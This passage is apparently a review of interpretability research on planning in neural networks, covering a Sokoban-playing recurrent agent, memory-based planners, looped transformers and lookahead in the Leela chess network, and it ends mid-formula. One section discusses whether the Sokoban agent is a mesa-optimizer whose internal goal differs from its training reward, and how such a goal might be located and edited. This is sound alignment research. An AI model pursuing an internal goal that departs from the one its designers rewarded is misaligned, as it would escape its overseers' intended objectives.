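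### Does this settle whether the network searches?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches. After studying its weights, they agreed with Bush and colleagues, who think it does.

The mechanism helps to explain why thinking time had shown no link to the amount of work A* does. The DRC extends routes for all the boxes at once, while A* has to examine combinations of their positions. The mechanism also suggests why the 2024 probes detected no separate values for competing plans. The probes tested for an estimate of future reward, but the choice between routes seems to depend on the strength of the path channels, which is spread along each route and changes as the route grows.

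For a single box, the network comes close to meeting the team's 2024 definition of search. Two candidate routes are active at the same time, a route weakens if it leads into a wall, and the stronger route suppresses the other. The network falls short mainly on evaluation, because the routes' activations reflect whether a route has connected, how straight it is and whether it has met an obstacle, rather than how much reward will follow. The activations could be a crude estimate of a route's worth, or just a by-product of how the route grew.

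There is less evidence that the network plans for the level as a whole. Sokoban is hard mostly because boxes get in each other's way, and the path channels handle each box separately. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, and they report that moving the agent by a single square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The unlabelled channels, some of which matter more on difficult levels, may compare complete solutions, but nobody has shown this.

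The team's wording has also become more cautious. The title of the early version includes the phrase "transition model and value function", but in the abstract published at ICLR in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues claim only part of a transition model and a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". In the conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues refer to "sort of a value function". That phrase is about right, because the weights contain a procedure that explores alternative routes and rejects some of them, which goes well beyond recalling a memorised answer, but it isn't yet clear that the network compares complete solutions.

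### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 because they were concerned that training could produce an AI system whose internal goal differs from the one its designers rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues present the DRC as a real example, because training, an optimisation process, produced a network that makes plans and selects among them by an internal standard. That standard differs from the training reward, though harmlessly: the reward penalised the agent for every step, but the path channels don't represent a route's length.

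Taufeeque and colleagues called this network a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box* in 2024, before anyone had analysed its weights. The label was bold at the time, because the team's slides define optimisation as considering many plans and picking the best, and their full 2024 paper said the network probably did not do something similar. The later analysis of the weights gives the claim much better support.

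How far it holds depends on what counts as having a goal. The network clearly directs its behaviour toward getting boxes onto targets, and it finds new routes when the old ones fail. But its "goal" seems to consist of kernels that start routes at targets and stop them there, along with the rules for which route survives. Researchers haven't found a separate objective that the rest of the network uses. The missing penalty for length could then mean that the network's goal differs slightly from its training reward, or that the network isn't maximising anything and simply follows a procedure that tends to solve Sokoban.

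A simpler network from the same line of research raises a similar doubt. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a network that solves loop-free mazes. The network marks dead ends as negative and works inward, marking a junction as negative when every branch beyond it is negative, until only the path between the two endpoints remains. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to help much in studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The DRC is more sophisticated, because it handles several boxes and chooses between routes, but its range of goals is also narrow.

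The concern about mesa-optimizers is that they would competently pursue a mistaken goal in new situations. A more informative experiment would be to edit a few weights to change what the DRC treats as a target, then see whether its whole planning procedure works toward the new target. If it did, researchers could locate and alter the goal separately from the planning. If the network instead stopped forming coherent plans, "mesa-optimizer" would describe it only loosely, because the same weights would encode both its goal and its method.

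## Agents that learn when to take extra steps

In the waiting experiments, researchers decided how long the DRC computed before acting. The DRC also sometimes appears to get extra ticks on its own before an irreversible push, by walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. Every move carries a penalty of 0.1 and the loop leaves the board unchanged, so the agent can gain only the three extra ticks per move.

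In one medium level, for example, the agent walks back and forth between the same few squares before it pushes anything. After six thinking steps, it goes straight to its first box and solves the level in fewer moves.

### When the agent paces

Taufeeque and colleagues defined a cycle as a sequence of steps that starts and ends in the same environment state. After merging overlapping cycles, they found 13,702 on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps of an episode, when the plan is least complete.

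Thinking steps largely replace these cycles. Making the agent think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles in its first five steps (60% for the smaller DRC(1,1)). Taufeeque and colleagues also stopped the agent just before it would have begun a cycle of N steps and gave it N thinking steps instead. They report in their summary of the work that this removed 82% of cycles. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then took the same path for at least 30 steps as it had after walking the cycle. The agent therefore seems to benefit from a cycle mainly because it provides extra ticks.

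The box probe shows how the plan changes during cycles. Plans improve fastest early in a level, so the researchers compared steps in cycles with steps outside cycles at the same point in other episodes. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the comparison steps. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points otherwise, hence the claim that plans change 60% faster during cycles. Plans also grew by 2.03 squares per step in cycles, compared with 1.37 outside them.

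The 60% figure largely reflects that plans at the start of cycles had more room to improve. They were 49 points short of a perfect score and closed about 2.0% of that gap per step, while the other plans were 32 points short and closed about 1.9%. A step in a cycle gives the network three ticks, like any other step, so walking in a loop shouldn't speed up its planning. The figure is good evidence that the agent paces when its plan is poor, but not that pacing improves a plan faster than ordinary play does.

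### Thinking or dithering?

The agent might also pace because it sets off along one route, its plan switches to another, and it turns back. This does happen, for example in the level with two equally good paths, perhaps because the agent moves before the competition between its path channels is over. If this explains the pacing, the agent never chooses to wait, and cycles are only a side effect of acting on an unfinished plan.

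All the evidence so far fits both explanations. An indecisive agent would also have a poor plan when it starts a cycle, would cycle mostly at the start of a level, and would stop cycling if it had time to choose a plan first.

A training experiment distinguishes them better. Taufeeque and colleagues trained new DRC(3,3) networks for 800 million steps with a no-op, an action that does nothing, which the original network lacked. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the network. The smaller the no-op penalty, the more often the networks used it. The total number of steps spent in cycles, counting no-ops, stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the networks had replaced some of their walking with standing still. A dithering agent has no obvious reason to do that, because at each step it is trying to get somewhere.

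This is the best evidence that pacing is learned, but it has weaknesses. An agent that has made the level unsolvable can also reduce its losses by choosing a no-op with a small penalty. With the training discount of 0.97, the total penalty is 3.33 for moving forever and 1.67 for standing still forever at 0.05 per step. The researchers left out cycles after the last box placement, which should remove most, but perhaps not all, of this effect. The flat total is also a little odd. If the networks' choices depended on both the penalty and the benefit of waiting, halving the penalty should have led to more waiting, unless extra ticks quickly stop being useful.

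Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 score was 31%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle, and they conclude that the network probably doesn't represent that it is pacing. This is weak evidence against learned pacing, because training can reinforce a delaying move even if the network doesn't represent it as a delay.

Both kinds of cycle probably occur. Reading the arrows for the agent's own path at the first step of each cycle would test this more directly. If the arrows lead to a box along the route the agent starts to walk, and later switch, the agent has changed its plan. If they already point somewhere else, the agent is more likely to be waiting.

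### What a wait has to earn

The rewards determine when pacing is worthwhile. Suppose a level takes 30 moves to solve, and that an agent which ruins it still gets three boxes onto targets before wandering until the limit of 120 steps. Solving the level earns 10 for finishing and 4 for the boxes, minus 3 for the moves, which makes 11. Failing earns 3 minus 12, or −9. The difference is 20, so each percentage point of success is worth 0.2, the price of two steps. A wait of six steps costs 0.6 and pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by three points. (The real price is slightly lower, because a failed episode runs to the limit whether or not the agent waits.)

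The published results support the figure of 20. During training, the network's success rate on medium levels rose by 28.7 percentage points and its average return rose from −0.98 to 4.52, a gain of 0.19 per percentage point.

By this calculation, the 4.7-point gain from six thinking steps on medium levels would outweigh the reward lost by taking them. But the agent was trained on unfiltered levels, and it eventually solved 99.3% of those without waiting. Waiting could add at most 0.7 points there, which is worth less than the reward lost by taking two extra steps. An agent that waited on every level would lose reward, so training can favour pacing only if the agent does it selectively.

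Discounting makes waiting more expensive still, because it postpones every later reward. Let V be the value of acting now, and V′ the value of acting from the same position after the extra ticks. A wait of n steps costs 0.1(1−γ^n)/(1−γ) and multiplies V′ by γ^n, so it pays if

γ^n (V′ + 3.33) > V + 3.33,

where 3.33 is 0.1/(1−γ), the cost of walking forever. For six steps, γ^n is 0.83, so V + 3.33 has to rise by 20%. If the boxes in the example reach their targets at moves 10, 17, 24 and 30, the chance of success must rise by this many percentage points:

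| Waiting steps | No discounting | Discounted, 10% chance without waiting | Discounted, 50% chance | Discounted, 77% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 8.4 | 16 | 22 |
| 12 | 6 | 18 | 36 | impossible |

On a typical medium level, where the agent already has about a 77% chance of success, a gain of 4.7 points is far too small to make up for the discounting over six steps of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile when the agent's chances are poor and a few ticks improve them a lot, as in the corridor traps. Some of the agent's tendency to act without waiting may therefore be a sensible response to its training. Discounting can justify acting while the outcome is still uncertain, but not making a push that the agent predicts will ruin the level.

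The gain from waiting is in fact concentrated in a minority of medium levels. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.9% of them that it had otherwise failed and failed 2.2% that it had otherwise solved. It solved another 19% with a higher return than before, 5.3% with a lower one and 50% with exactly the same return. (So many identical returns suggest that the comparison didn't charge the agent for the thinking steps.)

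### An agent that can pay for a simulation

An agent can make this trade-off more directly if thinking is a separate action that takes its own amount of time. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) uses such an agent to model how people and rats plan. The agent moves around a 4×4 maze whose edges wrap around, looking for a hidden goal. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns a reward and reappears on a random square, and it can return to the same goal for more reward until 20 simulated seconds have passed. A move takes 400 milliseconds. The agent can instead spend 120 milliseconds on a rollout, an imagined sequence of moves, so a rollout is worth doing if it saves more than 0.3 of a move on average.

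In a rollout, the network samples a move from its own policy, predicts the resulting square with a learned world model, and processes that prediction as if it were a real observation. It repeats this for up to eight moves, or until it imagines reaching the place where it believes the goal to be. The agent then returns to the hidden state it had before the rollout. At the next update, it receives the list of imagined moves as an extra input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal:

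h_{k+1} = φ(h_k, x_{k+1}, imagined moves, goal reached or not),

where h is the hidden state, x the ordinary input and φ the recurrent network. The weights stay fixed, so a rollout can improve the agent's behaviour only by changing its hidden state.

To measure this change, the researchers sampled one rollout that reached the goal and one that didn't, starting from the same maze, square and hidden state. The successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely.

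They also forced the agent to perform a set number of rollouts right after it first found the goal, then banned any more on the way back. The more rollouts it performed, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed on average. When they withheld the rollouts' results but kept the number of network updates the same, the benefit was much smaller. In this agent, extra updates do little unless they include the result of a rollout. The same control isn't possible for the DRC, which has no separate simulator to switch off.

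The trained agent chose to perform a rollout on about 30% of its updates, sometimes several in a row. It did so more often at the start of a trip and far from the goal. The 94 people who played the same game also took longer to think in these situations, though their thinking times correlated only weakly (0.19) with the agent's chance of a rollout. Banning rollouts reduced the agent's reward, and so did shuffling their timing while keeping their number the same. The shuffling result shows that the agent had learned when to perform rollouts as well as how to use their results.

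Smaller networks often performed more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size performed fewer as training went on. The rollouts seem to make up for a policy that isn't yet good enough to act well without them.

### When reward alone teaches an agent to think

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out when training should favour thinking. They assume that the agent has a thought state τ in addition to the environment state s. An ordinary action changes s and may earn a reward, while a thought action changes only τ and earns no reward. Both take one step, so they incur the same discount. They also assume that thought actions have predictable effects, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can always reach some reward.

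Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never thinks. If it thought for k steps before acting, its value would be γ^k times the value of acting from the final thought state, so it could do better by taking the same action immediately.

Thinking can therefore help only while the policy is imperfect. Policy iteration, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, repeatedly switches to whichever action has the best value under the current policy π. It chooses a thought that leads from τ to τ′ only if

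γ v_π(s,τ′) > r(s,a) + γ E[v_π(s′,τ)] for every ordinary action a.

The right-hand side includes the action that π currently takes, so v_π(s,τ′) must be greater than v_π(s,τ), which means the agent must already behave better after the thought than before it. The improvement must also be large enough to offset the discount. With γ = 0.9, a thought that raises the value from 0.50 to 0.60 is worth 0.54 now, so the agent can choose it as long as no ordinary action is worth more. A thought that raises the value only to 0.55 is worth 0.495, so the agent doesn't choose it. The agent stops thinking when another thought would no longer raise the value enough to offset the discount.

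Hanna and Corrado give the example of a corridor of ten squares and an agent with two thought states. Under the initial policy, the agent walks away from the goal in the first state and toward it in the second. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the first state thinks, which switches it to the second, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it skips the thought when it is close to the goal, and after ten it never thinks. Jensen and colleagues' networks also performed fewer rollouts later in training.

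The assumption about negative rewards matters because an agent that could think without penalty would do so just to delay a penalty. Sokoban breaks this assumption, but the DRC can't escape the step penalty by pacing, since pacing incurs the same penalty as any other move. The DRC also meets the main condition because, on some levels, its hidden state leads to better play after more ticks. In theory, reward alone can therefore teach it to pace, although the proof covers exact policy iteration, which real training only approximates.

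To test the idea, Hanna and Corrado first trained an agent by imitation to walk to either of two opposite corners of a 5×5 grid after outputting the symbol for that corner. The symbols had no effect on the grid. The agent then had to learn to visit both corners in order. It learned much faster when it could still output the symbols than when it couldn't, and it ended up outputting one symbol before each half of the trip. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing, with or without symbols.

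The agent that couldn't use symbols eventually learned by using ordinary moves in place of thoughts. Moving down two or three times in a row made it keep going to the lower corner. Pacing may work similarly, with the agent making moves for their effect on its hidden state.

### Thinking too much or too little

Training language models with reward only for correct final answers can move them toward thinking or away from it. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that, after a single training step from the original Qwen3-8B, rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones each moved the model toward its thinking mode. This fits the theory if answers with more thinking are more often correct. But training can evidently fail to reinforce thinking even when it is worth the extra computation. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes a model that could answer with or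 without thinking and soon stopped thinking on every question, however hard. The paper attributes this to how training assigned credit, and it gives the token that selects the mode a separate training signal from the rest of the answer.

In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained policies to choose how many loops to run for each action, up to eight, using the environment's reward and a small penalty for each loop. They also proved that choosing by situation can beat any fixed schedule. Suppose a fraction ε of situations needs K loops and the rest need one. A policy that always chooses correctly uses b = 1 + ε(K−1) loops on average and loses nothing. Any schedule that ignores the situation and uses no more than b loops on average loses at least εΔ(1−b/K), where Δ scales the loss in hard situations. If a tenth of situations need eight loops, b is 1.7 and the loss is at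 least 0.079Δ, hardly better than the 0.0875Δ from always stopping after one loop.

The proof assumes that the policy can identify hard situations, but learning to do this was difficult. Across twelve tasks, the trained policies used 3.3 loops on average. They beat the best policy with a fixed number of loops on seven tasks, but the difference was statistically significant on only three, and they did worse on four. Another policy chose how many loops to run using difficulty estimates from the simulator. On the nine tasks where the learned policy beat a fixed one with the same eight-loop cap, it achieved only 1% to 18% of the improvement achieved by the policy with simulator estimates.

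## An attention-based agent that plans over its memory

The Sokoban agents see the whole board, so their plans can form on the same grid as the walls and boxes. An agent in an unfamiliar town sees only the street in front of it and has to work out the layout from memory. *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) introduces an agent for this problem, the Episodic Planning Network (EPN). Before each move, the EPN applies the same attention block several times to everything in its memory.

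### New surroundings in every episode

Each episode puts the agent in a new environment and gives it one goal after another. It has to explore to reach the first goals, but it can reach later ones faster by combining moves it has already made. Its weights don't change during an episode, so anything it learns about the layout has to come from its memory.

The simplest version is the Memory&Planning Game, played on a 4×4 grid of symbols that changes with every episode. The agent sees only the symbol it is standing on and the goal symbol. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing "collect" on the goal symbol, then gets a new goal. It has 100 steps to collect as many goals as it can.

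Earlier agents with memories learned to explore this grid but not to plan in it. They did as well as an agent that explores perfectly and forgets everything each time it reaches a goal. These agents looked up relevant memories, combined them into one weighted sum and passed the sum through a small network. Ritter and colleagues suspected that the sum lost too much information, and that the small network couldn't plan with what was left.

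### How the planner works

Each memory records one move: the observation before it, the action, and the observation after it. Before every decision, the EPN attaches the current goal to each memory and stacks the results as the rows of a table, B_0. It then applies the update

B_{i+1} = f(B_i + φ(B_i))

for a fixed number of loops. The function f is a small network that processes each row separately, and φ is the attention step, which lets rows exchange information. Leaving out some details, row m receives

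φ(B)_m = Σ_n a_{mn} v_n, with a_{mn} proportional to exp(q_m · k_n / √d),

where q, k and v are vectors of length d that the network computes from each row with learned weights. Row m therefore takes in most from the rows whose k matches its q. If q describes where a move ends and k describes where a move starts, each memory takes in information from the moves that could follow it.

After the last loop, the EPN attaches its current observation to every row, passes each row through another small network, and keeps the largest value of each feature across all rows. A policy network turns the result into an action. Because the agent's location enters only at this point, the loops have to compute something useful from any starting place. Ritter and colleagues chose this design hoping that the loops would produce something like a map of distances to the goal.

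### Joining one remembered move per loop

Suppose there are five places, A to E. During one task the agent recorded the moves A→B and B→C, and during another it recorded C→D and D→E. It is now at A and its goal is E, a route it has never walked in one go. If each memory stores the number of moves to the goal, counting its own, the loops could work like this:

| Loops | A→B | B→C | C→D | D→E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
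| 0 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The memory D→E starts with a 1 because it ends at the attached goal. In the first loop, C→D matches D→E, which starts where C→D ends, so C→D gets a 2, one more than D→E's number. After three loops, A→B has a number, and the agent can take the action stored in it. After only two loops, no memory that starts at A has a number, so the agent would have to guess. If the agent had also recorded a move from A into a dead end, that memory would never get a number.

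This is value iteration over remembered moves instead of squares. The network could learn a different procedure, though, because training rewards it only for reaching goals.

### Street maps it had never seen

In the Memory&Planning Game, the EPN found shortest routes after only a few goals. It performed nearly as well as a hand-coded agent that explores without revisiting places and then plans perfectly.

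Ritter and colleagues then made a harder test from Google Street View photographs. Each episode takes place in a neighbourhood with five intersections, and the agent sees a photograph of its current view and one of its goal. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it has 200 steps. The EPN reached 28.7 goals per episode, about one every seven steps. MERLIN and MRA, two agents that have a similar memory but no planner, reached at most 14.5. An LSTM agent, which has neither, reached 10.0.

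These results come from streets that the agents had not trained on. According to the paper's appendix, the streets were in the south-eastern part of Paris, and the training maps included the other three parts. The agents had therefore trained on a similar style of city, although the paper describes the test streets as a held-out city.

The EPN took fewer steps per goal as an episode went on, and after 10 to 15 goals it took the minimum possible. In the last third of each episode, it scored 88% as high as a program that has the full map and always takes the shortest route. In neighbourhoods of seven and nine intersections, its score relative to that program's fell only slightly. The planner doesn't depend on the size of the map, because it applies the same rule to each memory, however many there are.

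That flexibility takes a lot of computation because every memory interacts with every other, so 100 memories make 10,000 pairs per loop. Ritter and colleagues tried a version that updates only the 50 most recent memories, each of which can still draw on all the others. This version achieved 92% of the full version's performance in the Memory&Planning Game.

### What more loops gave the agent

Ritter and colleagues compared planners with one, two and four loops, and performance improved with each increase. On maps with five intersections, two loops were nearly enough. On larger maps, the four-loop planner outperformed the two-loop planner by a wider margin, as you would expect if loops extend lookahead.

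They trained each planner separately with its own number of loops, as in the comparisons of value iteration networks. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a user could get better performance simply by allowing more computation time, although they introduce the result with that question.

Only one of their experiments ran a trained planner for more loops than it was trained with. They took an EPN trained with four loops, froze its planner, and replaced the policy network with a decoder, a small network trained to read the distance between a random place and a random goal. They trained six decoders, one for each loop count from one to six. Decoding improved with each added loop, including the fifth and sixth, mostly at longer distances. On one map with 12 intersections, the area where a decoder could read the distance spread outward from the goal with more loops.

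This shows that the planner's output contains more information about distant places after six loops than after four, but not that the agent would reach more goals. Each decoder was trained on the output of a particular number of loops, while the agent's policy network had only ever received the output of four. This mismatch could matter, since *FlexLoop* (2026) reports that looped policies trained at a fixed depth get much worse when they run for fewer loops, although six loops would be more than this agent was trained with.

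### Is it value iteration?

Ritter and colleagues conclude that the EPN learned an algorithm similar to value iteration. The spreading distances fit this well, but the evidence comes only from decoding. The researchers did not intervene on the planner, for example by changing the distance stored in one memory to see whether the agent takes a different street. The decoders are also more powerful than the linear probes used on the DRC, so they may do some of the computation themselves. Training the same decoders on a planner with random weights would show how much, but the paper doesn't report this control.

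A later study, Fang and Rajan's *From Memories to Maps* (2025), gives a more specific reason for caution about treating decodable values as evidence of value iteration. They trained a three-layer transformer (a network built mainly from attention layers) to choose the best action in unfamiliar mazes from a list of remembered moves, using examples of correct actions instead of rewards. In 5×5 grids, a decoder could read each place's value accurately from the network, but it was more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the number of moves. The network seems to work out where places are in space, then head in the goal's direction.

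The EPN's decoders could be detecting the same kind of geometric map. Places a few moves apart are usually also close together on a street map, so decoding distance doesn't distinguish the two explanations well. A better test would use a neighbourhood divided by a river with a single bridge, where places on opposite banks can be close together but many moves apart.

Fang and Rajan also trained a network on branching mazes, where the straight-line direction to the reward is little help. They blocked the part of the network that represents the agent's current place from reading memories from the middle of the route, and the network still chose correctly. They take this as evidence against planning a path at decision time. However, the memories had already exchanged information in earlier layers. Memories on the path between the maze's root and the reward carried a tag, and these tags appeared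 to spread outward from the reward. The network could then read the correct turn from memories of its current place.

So the network does combine moves into a route, but it does this within its memories, before the agent's location affects the computation. The EPN's design encourages this. The tags are simpler than values because they mark only whether a move lies on the critical path. This is enough in these mazes because the agent needs to turn left or right at only 6 of the 127 places and can go back toward the root from all the others.

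Attention layers can perform value updates. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) constructs a transformer in which each layer performs one round of temporal-difference learning, which moves a state's estimated value toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The attention weights are the same in every layer, much as in a looped network. But the weights were chosen to produce these updates, so the result doesn't show what the EPN learned.

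### Reach per loop

Convolutions like the DRC's carry information only one square per layer, but attention can combine two memories in a single loop even if the agent recorded them 80 steps apart on opposite sides of town. This is possible because the attention weights depend on what the memories contain. The EPN also attaches the goal to every memory from the start.

The number of loops an attention-based planner needs therefore depends on how much of the route it can work out per loop. In the table above, it added one move at a time, but it could instead join whole stretches of route if each memory stored the place its stretch leads to. In the first loop, A→B would join B→C to make a stretch from A to C, and C→D would join D→E to make one from C to E. In the second loop, those two stretches would join to connect A to E, so the planner would need two loops instead of three. After k loops,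 joining stretches covers 2^k moves, while adding one move at a time covers k+1. A route of 64 moves would therefore take 6 loops instead of 63.

Joining stretches, however, requires more storage than counting backward from the goal, which needs only one number per memory. Where paths branch, a stretch could lead to several places, and the planner hasn't yet determined which is on the way to the goal. It must either keep a set of places for each memory or risk dropping the right one.

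Theoretical results confirm that attention can roughly double its reach with each added layer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can follow a chain of k references through a sequence with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is 8 layers for 64 references. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs transformers with L ≥ 3 layers that look 1 + 2^{L−3} steps ahead in a graph, which is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. Its proof that training can find a search algorithm covers only a two-layer network, which doesn't use doubling.

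The best experimental evidence for doubling comes from Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained a six-layer transformer to name the next step toward a goal in graphs with up to 41 places, where finding the goal could require looking 20 steps ahead. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to see what those weights depended on. The results fit an algorithm in which every place stores a set of places reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double. This network had six different layers rather than one repeated block, and it learned from correct answers, not rewards. It also could hardly have solved the longest searches without a faster method, since six layers that each added one step would not have been enough.

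Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained transformers, again on correct answers, to follow a chain of up to 15 links around a ring of 16 places. They then used probes to find when each place along an eight-link chain could be read from the network's activations. Networks with 16 loops of a two-layer block mostly advanced about one link per loop and finished by loop 12, although doubling the distance covered with each loop would have taken only three or four loops. Networks with four loops of an eight-layer block advanced several links per loop. The number of loops available to a network in training therefore seems to determine how many links it follows per loop.

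This study also included an intervention. In networks with eight loops, Sesodia and colleagues copied the intermediate state from a run that had started at a different place. The network then finished the other run's chain and gave its answer, so it was using the stored position. (When they copied a state from a different ring, which should have combined the two chains, the expected answer appeared in only one of five networks.)

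No experiment shows that the EPN's reach doubles with each loop, and its decoding results suggest slower growth. Ritter and colleagues estimate that a typical map has about 380 pairs of start and goal, which implies about 20 distinct positions. If reach doubled, four loops would cover 16 moves, probably enough for almost every route on such a map. The fifth and sixth loops should then have added very little, but the decoders kept improving. This isn't conclusive, because later loops might also correct errors in distances that earlier loops had found.

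### A looped transformer trained by reinforcement learning

Looped Actor is the best recent test of added loops in an attention-based agent. Rusch and colleagues trained it with rewards on the unfiltered Boxoban levels. It receives the whole board as input and keeps no memory between moves. On each move, it repeats a block of two transformer layers until its action probabilities almost stop changing, up to 16 loops.

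Rusch and colleagues also trained versions that always run 4, 8 or 16 loops. The 16-loop version matched the agent that decides when to stop, while the 4-loop and 8-loop versions solved substantially fewer levels. As with the EPN, these are separately trained networks, and they did not run any of them for more than 16 loops.

With a single set of weights, the agent does choose different numbers of loops. In levels it went on to solve, it averaged about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the number of pushes left. The increase in solved levels is much smaller than the one loop per push that a convolutional planner might need. But the agent stops when its next action has settled, whether or not it has worked out the rest of the solution, so we can infer little from the small increase about how far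 it looks ahead.

Rusch and colleagues trained probes to predict which box an optimal solution pushes at a given point, and in which direction. The results were less clear-cut than the EPN's spreading map. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push and from 30% to 45% for the fourth, but only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth. If each loop simply added another push to the end of a plan, later loops should have helped most with distant pushes.

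The probes may underestimate the agent's plans, though. They test for the sixteenth push in the sequence, whereas the DRC stores which way each box will leave a square but not when. If Looped Actor stores its plan the same way, it could represent most of the solution and still score poorly on this test. Probing each square for the direction of its next push, as Bush and colleagues did, would show whether later loops extend the plan or mainly improve its first few moves.

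## Lookahead across the layers of a chess network

Lookahead may not require a network to apply the same layers repeatedly, as the DRC, the EPN and Looped Actor do. In those agents, each pass is naturally thought of as one more step of lookahead. A network with many different layers could instead work out the next move in its early layers and later moves in higher layers, with separate weights for each. The best-studied example is the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which runs 15 different layers once each.

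### A network trained to predict the result of a search

Leela normally chooses moves as AlphaZero does, with the network guiding a tree search that uses the real rules of chess. Leela can also play without the search, by making whichever move the network gives the highest probability.

The network is a transformer with roughly 100 million weights, and it keeps a vector of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer runs 24 separate attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Attention can move information between any two squares within a single layer. To score a move, the network combines the final vectors of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on.

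The engine generated the training data by playing against itself, using the search. For each position, training adjusted the network's move probabilities to match each move's share of search visits. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) reran this search on chess puzzles with its original settings, and it typically stopped after a little over 800 visits. The network therefore learned to predict, in one pass, the result of a search with hundreds of evaluations. Guez and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which a network imitates a planner almost perfectly. The chess network could make these predictions by looking ahead, or by recognising the kinds of moves that the search tends to favour.

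### Puzzles that shallow rules don't solve

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for lookahead in positions that seem to require it. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move. They count both sides' moves, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move.

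In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of this third move.

To find puzzles like this, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, while the main network gave each of them at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, to make the line predictable. About 22,500 puzzles passed. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results therefore describe an unusual set of positions, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in all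 of them.

### Altering the squares of future moves

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position that differed by a single piece or pawn. They chose the change so that the main network no longer favoured the original winning move, while the weak network's output barely changed. They then ran the main network on the original position, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the winning move fell, that square's original activations must have held information that the move depended on.

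The square that mattered most changed with depth across the layers, which are numbered from 0 to 14. In early layers it was the square where the two positions differed, in the middle layers it was the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example), and in the last layers it was the landing square of the first move. Replacing the activations at the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1−p)), by 1.88 on average, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among all the remaining squares averaged only 0.55.

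The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even when it landed on a different square from the other moves. This is surprising if the network follows a line of play move by move. One explanation Jenner and colleagues suggest is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse. That seems right, since a knight sacrifice looks better, if anything, when the pawn can't take the knight.

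### Heads that connect one move to another

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), affected the answer far more than any other. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The head's position also fits the earlier result that the third move's square stops affecting the answer around layer 12, where L12H12 passes on that square's information.

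Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. In puzzles with more than three moves, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what a piece would attack after a move it hasn't made yet.

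The effects are weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In these puzzles, setting the other 4,095 weights of L12H12 to zero had a larger effect than removing the single weight, so this head may mainly matter for sacrifices.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third move. Given the first move's landing square t, the probe scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third move,

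score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t),

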